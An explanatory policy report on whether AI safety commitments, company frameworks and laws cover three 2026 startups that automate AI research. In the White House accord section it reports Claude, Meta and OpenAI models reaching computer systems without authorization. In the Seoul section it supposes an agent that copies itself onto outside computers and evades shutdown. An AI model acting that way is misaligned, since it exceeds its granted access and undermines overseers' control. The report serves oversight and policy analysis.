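# Do frontier AI safety commitments and laws cover new startups that automate AI research?

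## The new startups and what they are building

In automated AI research, AI systems propose, run and judge experiments aimed at improving AI, while people direct or review the work. In 2026 three startups, Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, each raised between $650 million and $1.2 billion to develop it. Safety rules for AI developers already exist in voluntary agreements, company policies, American state laws and European Union law. Each rule applies to companies based on criteria such as the computing power used to build their models, their revenue or whether they signed a document. So whether the rules cover these three startups depends on what they are building, how far along they are and whose technology they use.

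### The research loop

Automated research runs as a loop. In Discovery Loop's version, AI agents propose an experiment, run it, study the results and try again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). An agent is a language model that can produce text and also act on a computer, such as by editing files and starting programs.

Andrej Karpathy (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, published a version of automated AI research in March that is small enough to follow step by step. An agent starts with the code for training a small language model on a single graphics chip. It edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, and checks whether the result improved. It then keeps or discards the change and tries another. The person writes only a plain-text file of instructions for the agent and reads a log of the experiments in the morning. At five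 minutes each, at most 96 experiments fit into an eight-hour night.

Larger systems divide the work more finely. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system with separate stages for generating ideas, planning, running experiments, building comparisons, analysis and writing reports. A controlling program oversees many parallel agents and checks each stage against set criteria. Ha adds this structure because agents working alone consider a narrow range of ideas and favor immediate improvements, so they miss changes that would pay off only after several others. Karpathy's keep-or-discard rule also misses such changes. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports a similar shortage of new ideas among 936 agents that 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks, though the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Most of their experiments used models of at most 14 billion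 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the trial is weaker evidence about research on large models.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea, a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, including itself or its successors, and each gain speeds up the next. In Karpathy's program, the small model improves overnight, but the agent doing the research stays the same, so the next night's work goes no faster. The loop would close only if the improved model took over as the researcher.

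Even then, the pace would depend on the size of the gains. If each generation halved the time to the next, a first step of twelve months would be followed by steps of six months, three months and so on, and in theory the whole series would fit into two years. If each generation gained less than the one before, progress would slow. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) treats the question as open. It also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement.

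### Three companies

Large laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use their own models to speed up their research, but they make money by selling models. The startups' business is using AI to develop better AI.

| | Recursive | Discovery Loop | Mirendil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | About January 2026 | August 2026 | Founders left Anthropic in December 2025; public launch in June 2026 |
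| Staff | Fewer than 30 in May | 43 in December | "A small team" in November |
| Money raised | $650 million | $1.2 billion | $200 million in June, $1 billion in November |
| Valuation | $4.65 billion | Undisclosed; Business Insider reported talks at around $10 billion in August | About $1 billion in June; $5 billion in November, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Lead investors | GV (Alphabet's venture capital arm), Greycroft | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins in June; Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital in November |
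| Other investors include | Nvidia, AMD | Alphabet, Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins | Nvidia, Google, Battery Ventures |

Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, announced itself on May 13. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it with seven co-founders, several of them from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It has the most ambitious stated mission of the three startups, which is to build AI that discovers knowledge, improves itself and keeps evolving without a fixed end point. One co-founder, Jeff Clune, worked on the AI Scientist, a system that conducts computer-science research on its own. In the University of British Columbia's announcement *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune looks forward to communities of agents that build on their own earlier discoveries. The Next Web reported that Recursive plans to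 work in stages, starting with a system that would have the abilities of "50,000 doctors" and would automate AI research.

The company's first model, Flint, came out in October. It is a free coding model that runs on a laptop, and Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, presents it as a first step toward the company's larger goal. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, it has 40 billion parameters, of which only 2.5 billion are active for any one token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). By the company's figures, Flint leads models of the same design with fewer than 50 billion parameters on three tests of coding by agents. People and agents built it together in under four months with an in-house research system, the Eureka Machine, which "helped develop nearly every part" of the process. That wording leaves unclear how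 much of the work the system did and how much people did. Flint is still a long way from the self-improving system in the company's mission statement.

Discovery Loop has the best-known founders. Jeff Dean, who had led much of Google's AI work, left Google in August to found it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its charter names a public purpose alongside profit. It plans to have agents run thousands of experiments at once, first on its own machine learning and later on problems such as developing better medicines and making solar energy cheaper.

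So far the company's evidence is about effort. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents worked on the company's models and infrastructure. A loop can be any length and can end in a discarded change. If each took five minutes, as in Karpathy's program, a single chip would complete 5,000 in about seventeen days. Dean also says the staff are ten or more times as productive per person as what they have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that the post does not name. The post describes custom software for storing code, scheduling experiments and coordinating agents, and mentions early results that the company has begun to share with a small group of other firms, but it identifies no finished model and gives no test score.

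Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, met at Google and moved to Anthropic in late 2024. There Mehta started and led the effort to automate AI research, according to *mirendil building the system that builds systems*, by Mirendil's investor Kleiner Perkins. The founders plan to sell to outsiders what the large laboratories keep for their own use. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes the product as AI that takes over a researcher's job, from planning experiments and tuning settings to testing the resulting models and starting another training run. With it, a university biology laboratory could build a model of drug targets without a machine-learning team. According to a job posting described by the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Mirendil plans to develop self-improving AI in simulated settings using reinforcement learning, a form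 of training by trial and error.

Mirendil had no product in June. By November its reported valuation had risen fivefold. Rojas (2026) notes in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* that the same valuation had already appeared in reports of talks in September. Mirendil (2026) says the new money is meant to put frontier AI research "within reach of every scientist and engineer".

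Other new labs resemble these startups in size or method more than in aim. AMI Labs, AI pioneer Yann LeCun's startup, raised $1.03 billion in March, four months after it was founded. But it is building world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave. Magic, another small lab, is trying to make large models cheaper to train.

### How Mirendil built Mirendil-Base

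In October, Mirendil published an account of how one researcher, working with agents, produced a large coding model called Mirendil-Base in three and a half months. The work was pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) puts the model at between 100 and 500 billion parameters, and says a model of that size normally takes at least dozens of people, and hundreds at a large company (*什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？*, 2026).

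The project began with an empty code repository. The researcher and the agents could use general-purpose machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, but no existing pretraining framework or inherited code. Their data came from public sources such as GitHub and the open web. In *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) adds that the company bought no data and used neither synthetic data nor distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). According to 凤凰网, the project used some popular open-source projects as patterns, which qualifies the claim that it was built "from scratch".

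The researcher chose which approaches to pursue, decided which results to trust, and stopped or redirected the work at critical points. Those decisions matter a great deal in pretraining because a choice of architecture or data mix that looks good in a small experiment can fail in the full run, and a mistake discovered late wastes most of the budget.

The agents did nearly all the rest of the work. They wrote more than 99% of the code, which covered the training infrastructure, model architecture, training algorithms and data processing. They also ran experiments and diagnosed failures. The agents handled the middle steps of the loop (write, run, measure), while the researcher proposed directions and judged the results. The agents' share of the code is a poor measure of their share of the research, because a decision the researcher stated in one sentence could take the agents thousands of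 lines to carry out.

Computing cost less than $10 million, which covered the agents' own usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final run, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). The list does not include pay or anything the company's founders had learned at Google and Anthropic.

Mirendil measured the result on seven outside code repositories that appeared only after the training, so the model could not have memorized them. The measure was cross-entropy in bits per byte. For each token that actually came next, one takes the probability *p* that the model had given it, adds up −log₂ *p* over the whole text, and divides by the number of bytes. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score zero. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) gives the averages:

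| Model | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 0.193 |
| Mirendil-Base | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.243 |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | 0.247 |

Mirendil-Base needed about 9% fewer bits than DeepSeek's model and 15% more than Kimi-K3. That is a strong result for one researcher and $10 million, but the test measured only how well the models predict the next piece of code, not whether they can fix a program. Mirendil-Base also specializes in code, which should help it against general models on this test. The company itself noted that Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 had already gone through post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training often makes plain prediction worse, so DeepSeek and Nemotron are the fairer comparisons.

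凤凰网 doubts that the project has lowered the barrier to entry by much, because an outsider would still need money, chips and someone with the judgment to direct the agents. Mirendil would agree in part. According to 杨's summary, the company sees the bottleneck moving from specialist labor to computing power, data and the researcher's judgment. A laboratory could then grow by buying computing power instead of hiring people. When the account appeared, a larger version of the model was about 80% through its training, and a third, even larger version was about 19% through. Mirendil said it had not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.

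Fern is a further-trained version of Mirendil-Base that can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of an agent's logs. Mirendil's platform, Lor, runs hundreds of agents in parallel on Fern or other developers' models, and the company uses it every day. In mid-November, outsiders could use Lor only by invitation and could not yet use Fern, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

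### What the rules count

Several of the rules measure a model by its training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model like Flint, only the active parameters count. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Each of these rules applies above a set amount of training computation, called a compute threshold. The two thresholds that matter most here are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, about 30 and 300 times GPT-3's total.

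The computation used to train a model is an imperfect measure of its ability. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, or around half of what GPT-3 took, at a cost of about $500,000. A company devoted to finding better training methods may need less computation than its rivals to get the same result.

Revenue is a second common measure, and it does not include money from investors. Flint is free, Lor is free during its trial period, and Discovery Loop has announced no product for sale, so all three companies probably earn little or nothing. Their staffs are very small relative to their budgets. Much of what they build may also stay in internal use, meaning a company runs a model for its own research without offering it to outsiders. A rule that takes effect when a product is released would not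 cover those models.

A startup can automate research with models it did not develop. Mirendil-Base was Mirendil's first model, so the agents that wrote its code must have run on a different model, most likely another developer's. Alphabet has invested in all three companies, directly or through Google or GV. Some laws add together the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but a minority investment does not usually amount to control.

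There are several kinds of rules. Voluntary commitments, such as those from the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, apply only to the companies that sign them. A frontier safety framework is a company's own published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. State laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with more requirements for developers that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models and presumes that those above 10^25 FLOP carry systemic risk. Startups of any size also depend on investors for money, on cloud providers for chips and often on other laboratories for models, and any of these can impose conditions by contract.

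## The Seoul commitments and the White House accord: who has signed

Two voluntary agreements set out safety measures for developers of the most capable AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the second, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. A company has obligations under either agreement only if it signs, regardless of its budget or what its models can do. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil have signed neither.

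The agreements are not legally binding, even on signatories. No regulator checks whether companies keep their promises or fines them if they don't. But signing puts the promises on record, so customers, journalists and governments can later compare them with what the company did.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four lay out a procedure for severe risks:

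1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models, taking into account what a model can do, the setting in which the company builds and uses it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and monitors how close each model is to crossing one.
3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. These include security for unreleased model weights (the values of a model's parameters), since anyone who copies the weights has the model.
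4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a startup with hundreds of research agents had signed. It might set its threshold for intolerable risk at an agent that could copy itself onto outside computers and avoid being shut down. It would then test each new model for the skills this requires, such as breaking into a server, and tighten its controls as models got better at them. If a model in training came close to the threshold and the controls could not keep the risk below it, the startup would have to stop the training.

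In the other four paragraphs, signatories promise to keep improving their methods, assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also affirm a list of current best practices, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior from a model.

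The signatories agreed to publish all of this in a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in France on February 10, 2025. Each company picks its own risks, thresholds and tests, and may revise them later if it publishes its reasons. The text does not mention automated AI research, so a company could sign and publish a framework that covers only biological weapons and cyberattacks. Several large laboratories chose to include automated AI research in their frameworks.

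The commitments cover only "frontier" AI, which the signatories define as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition has no compute threshold, and each company judges whether its own model qualifies. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 would fall far short today.

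Under that definition, a signature from one of the three startups might change little at first, because Recursive's Flint is a small model, Mirendil-Base specializes in code, and Discovery Loop has not identified a finished model. But the phrase "models or systems" could also cover Mirendil's platform Lor, which can run hundreds of agents on other developers' models. If one of those models is among the most advanced, the combination could count as a frontier system even though Mirendil did not train the model.

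The commitments seem to cover research before release. This matters more for these companies than for most, since they may use their best models mainly in-house. Signatories promise to assess risks across the whole AI lifecycle, "including before deploying" a model, and to protect weights they have not released. Their promise to stop applies to developing a model as well as deploying it.

The coverage has two weaknesses. Signatories assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that an early assessment is unnecessary. The text also doesn't define "deploy". A company that uses a finished model for its own research has arguably deployed it, but a company that takes "deploy" to mean release to customers could delay the assessment for months while the model helps build its successor.

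### The twenty signatories

Sixteen organizations signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one later addition of names, on February 7, 2025. The new signatories were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The table compares the full Seoul list with the White House accord.

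| Company | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| Nvidia | Joined February 2025 | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed May 2024 | Attended, did not sign |
| Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | Signed May 2024 | Not signed |
| Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | Joined February 2025 | Not signed |
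| Recursive, Discovery Loop, Mirendil | Not signed | Not signed |

The three startups are missing from the Seoul list because of timing. When the British government last added names, Mirendil's founders were still at Anthropic, and neither Recursive nor Discovery Loop existed. A company does not have to be large to join, since Magic, a small lab with a published safety policy, is on the list.

It is much less clear how a company would join now. The British government's page gives no procedure, entry criteria or closing date, and as of June 2026 it showed no additions after the four in February 2025. Those four were added days before the French summit, when the British government had an obvious reason to update the list. Attention has since moved elsewhere. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" along with security and innovation. MeriTalk,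 a news site on government technology, describes this as a change in tone from the safety focus of the first summit in 2023. A startup could still make a public promise by adopting the Seoul text on its own website, but nobody appears to be asking startups to do so.

Signatories' commitments do not cover the companies they invest in, either. Google and Nvidia, both signatories, are among the startups' backers, but each made promises only about its own models. The one indirect link is through startups that rent a signatory's model. The signatory's risk assessment is supposed to consider foreseeable use and misuse, which by now includes customers using the model to automate AI research. This link weakens once a startup trains its own model and moves its agents onto it.

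The signatories have a mixed record of keeping the promise. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the nonprofit evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. xAI had labeled its framework a draft, and none of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve. The four late joiners signed only a few days before the deadline, although Magic already had a policy.

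Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the promise to check. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* called the pledge close to the best one could hope for, but added that people paid "almost no attention" to the content of existing company policies or to whether companies followed them. At the earlier 2023 summit in Britain, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

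### The White House accord

The accord is newer, shorter and more specific about who inside a company should do what. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

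Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unintended access to technical systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
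- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer fits automated AI research well. The Claude incidents began in evaluation environments, which shows that a model can do something unintended on somebody else's system without a customer using it. A startup that leaves hundreds of agents running experiments overnight, with permission to write and execute code, faces the same sort of risk every day. Because the monitoring begins during training, a company that had signed could not avoid it by keeping the model in-house.

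The accord requires less of signatories in other ways. Mascellino's account mentions no promise to halt development if a risk proves unmanageable, which is the strongest element of the Seoul text. It also mentions no compute, revenue or capability test for deciding which models are "frontier". Signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which may close some of these gaps.

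Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The document is one page long, plus a page of signatures, and the original version had no penalties or timetable.

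The timetable came on December 3, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. These were the same six companies as in September, so the accord had gained no new participants in its first two months.

Each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment to a board review is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January, in the White House wording that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish,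 as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The startups are absent from this list for a different reason than from the Seoul one. All three existed by September 29, and two had already announced funding of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the accord grew out of conversations among the heads of very large companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea while talking with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner. He then discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent around a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, according to press accounts collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

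Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", but press accounts mention no procedure for joining and no invitation to smaller developers.

A small company would also find parts of the accord awkward to carry out, because three of the four layers depend on people other than those who build the model. At Discovery Loop, which has 43 employees, an internal team of four would be nearly a tenth of the staff. Boards of young startups usually consist of founders and investors, so an independent committee might mean recruiting new directors. With $1.2 billion, the company could easily cover the cost. A startup could adapt the scheme by relying more on an outside auditor, but the signatories have not published a version for small developers.

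### Pressure on companies that have not signed

The commitments can influence companies that have not signed them. If most leading developers publish safety frameworks and hire auditors, customers and job candidates may come to expect the same of a new company. Many of these startups' founders worked at signatory companies and may bring those practices with them.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary promises spread in this way. In July 2023 seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House, and on September 12 eight more made matching ones, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share safety practices. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* treats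 the forum's founding as a sign that the promises mattered. Ten of the fifteen companies later signed the Seoul commitments, whose list of best practices repeats much of what was promised in 2023, including outside testing, protection against insider theft and labels for AI-generated content. By February 2025 three Chinese companies and a small startup had also signed the Seoul commitments.

But most signatories gave up little by signing. The security consultancy NCC Group observed in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the Seoul commitments matched what most frontier developers already did, and that signing would help them keep their customers' confidence. If a company was going to test its models anyway, its signature is weak evidence that signing changed its behavior.

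A startup that automates AI research has less reason to sign. It has few or no customers to reassure, and it would have to build the kind of testing program that the large laboratories already have. The Seoul promise to stop developing a model that cannot be made safe could also hurt it far more. A company founded to build self-improving AI might have nothing else to sell, whereas Google could halt one model and still sell advertising and cloud computing.

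There is no visible penalty for staying out, either. Investors put just over $3 billion into the three startups in 2026, though none of them had signed either list. Some investors may have asked for safety measures privately, but they evidently did not insist that the startups sign. Microsoft and Amazon, which depend on government goodwill much more than a startup does, felt able to attend the lunch without signing the accord. A company that never signs also avoids the embarrassment of missing a deadline, as eight of the Seoul signatories appear to have done.

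The record gives little reason to expect these startups to sign the commitments without being asked. The lists grew mainly when someone influential sought signatories, as the White House did in 2023 and Zuckerberg and Huang did before the September lunch. A government could probably get at least some of the startups to sign by asking publicly, since refusing a public request is harder than not volunteering. The accord's signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, which could apply to the startups without their agreement.

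## What company safety frameworks say about automated AI research

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds for automated AI research, the kind of work that Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil do, but each framework applies only to the company that wrote it. A startup writing its own policy would probably begin by copying one of them. But the thresholds rely on things a new company lacks, such as a large research staff and years of records of its own progress.

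### How a framework works

The three frameworks broadly follow the procedure in the Seoul commitments, from identifying a risk to deciding whether to continue. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a risk calls for stronger safeguards. The companies test their models against these thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company may not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A Critical rating does not by itself prevent release. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough, with advice from a group of its own leaders. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had rated earlier models High, but after one round of tests it announced that it could not rule out Critical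 abilities. Then on November 17, 2026, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with Critical ratings for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The main worry about automated AI research is speed. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that faster AI research could make every other danger on its list, including help with biological weapons, develop very quickly.

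Research ability is also hard to test because no single exam captures it. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to try the model on a few tasks, including an open-ended research project with a written report and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Tests like these measure what a model can do in a few days, but a company also needs to know whether its research as a whole is speeding up.

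### The thresholds

| Company and level | Threshold | What the company does once it gets there | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Security research, monitoring of all critical AI development, alignment testing, outside review of its risk reports | Yes, by its own determination in November 2026, based on expected future models |
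| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls | Yes, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No |
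| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Protects the model weights and reviews the safety case for large-scale internal use | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost | The same, with tighter protection of the weights | Not by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

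Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The company reaches the threshold if it meets either a staff test or a pace test. To meet the staff test, its models would have to be able to replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five of the staff's.

The pace test requires AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, making two years' progress in one. This is a high bar because gains in computing power and efficiency multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, so effective computing grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, a roughly 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

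Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It reaches the threshold only if automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July the company clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For instance, if research became twice as hard while AI made researchers twice as effective, the pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not have reached the threshold.

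Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to do ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers. It also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by employees or models. It will test its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings in risk reports, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

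The policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a government-backed team could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it to cause one. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations unilaterally. A startup that copied only Anthropic's own commitments would therefore adopt weaker standards than Anthropic recommends for the industry.

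OpenAI published the current version of its framework in April 2025 and in May 2026 called it "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI 2026). Its Critical level has the strictest consequence of the three companies' thresholds, but according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Another post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, adds that the framework gives no criterion for a "superhuman" research scientist. It also points out that self-improvement was the only risk category for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators on GPT-5.5, an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for Critical biological and cyber abilities, but its section on self-improvement tests concerns the High level.

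Google DeepMind's wording comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. That version extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds. Anthropic's risk reports also cover some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### How Anthropic decided that it had reached its threshold

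On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the pace test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the safety assessment covers a single model, while the statement in the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading. The prospectus does not identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

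METR, an outside evaluator, had already found the question very close. Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November that Anthropic had crossed it.

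The measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's best estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The public also cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

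The policy did not require Anthropic to stop work when it reached the threshold, and the company had already carried out some of its planned responses. It had launched its security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October, months before the target date, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

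### Applying a threshold at a startup

Suppose a startup with 40 researchers adopts Anthropic's threshold word for word. It runs hundreds of agents on a model rented from another developer and also trains its own models.

If each researcher costs $1 million a year, the whole staff costs $40 million, and agents that could do all their work would meet the staff test at any cost up to $200 million a year. But if a person still has to choose the directions and judge the results, as at Mirendil, the agents do not fully replace the staff, and the company has not met the test. It could go years without meeting the test, even if each researcher were directing work that once took dozens of people.

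Even if the agents eventually replaced all 40 people, the result would be hard to compare with Anthropic's. A small company might work on one narrow kind of model, which could make the test easier to meet, because agents could take over its research without being able to run a large laboratory's. But the few people at a startup may spend most of their time on the judgments that are hardest to automate, and the test could then be harder to meet than at Anthropic.

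A further problem is that Anthropic's staff test refers to "our models", but the startup's agents run on another company's. Under a literal reading, the startup could replace its entire staff with rented agents and never meet the test. The startup would have to rewrite the test to cover any system it uses, including the software that coordinates the agents. That software can matter a lot, because hundreds of agents that check and build on one another's experiments may achieve what a single copy of the same model cannot.

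The pace test covers the company's progress as a whole, so it suits a system of agents better, but it needs a baseline. Suppose that in its first full year the startup uses investors' money to increase its computing power fivefold and finds training methods that are four times as efficient. Its effective computing has grown 20-fold. AI has done much of the startup's research from the beginning, so there is no earlier pace to compare this with. The startup could use the baseline from Anthropic's example, in which effective computing grows ninefold in a normal year. Because growth compounds, the comparison uses logarithms. Log 20 ÷ log 9 is about 1.4, so the startup has made about 1.4 normal years of progress in one year, less than the two that would meet the test.

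Much of that came from buying chips. If computing power had grown only threefold, as in the normal year, the total would have been 12-fold, or about 1.1 normal years. An outsider who saw only the 20-fold figure might credit the agents with gains that came from the extra chips.

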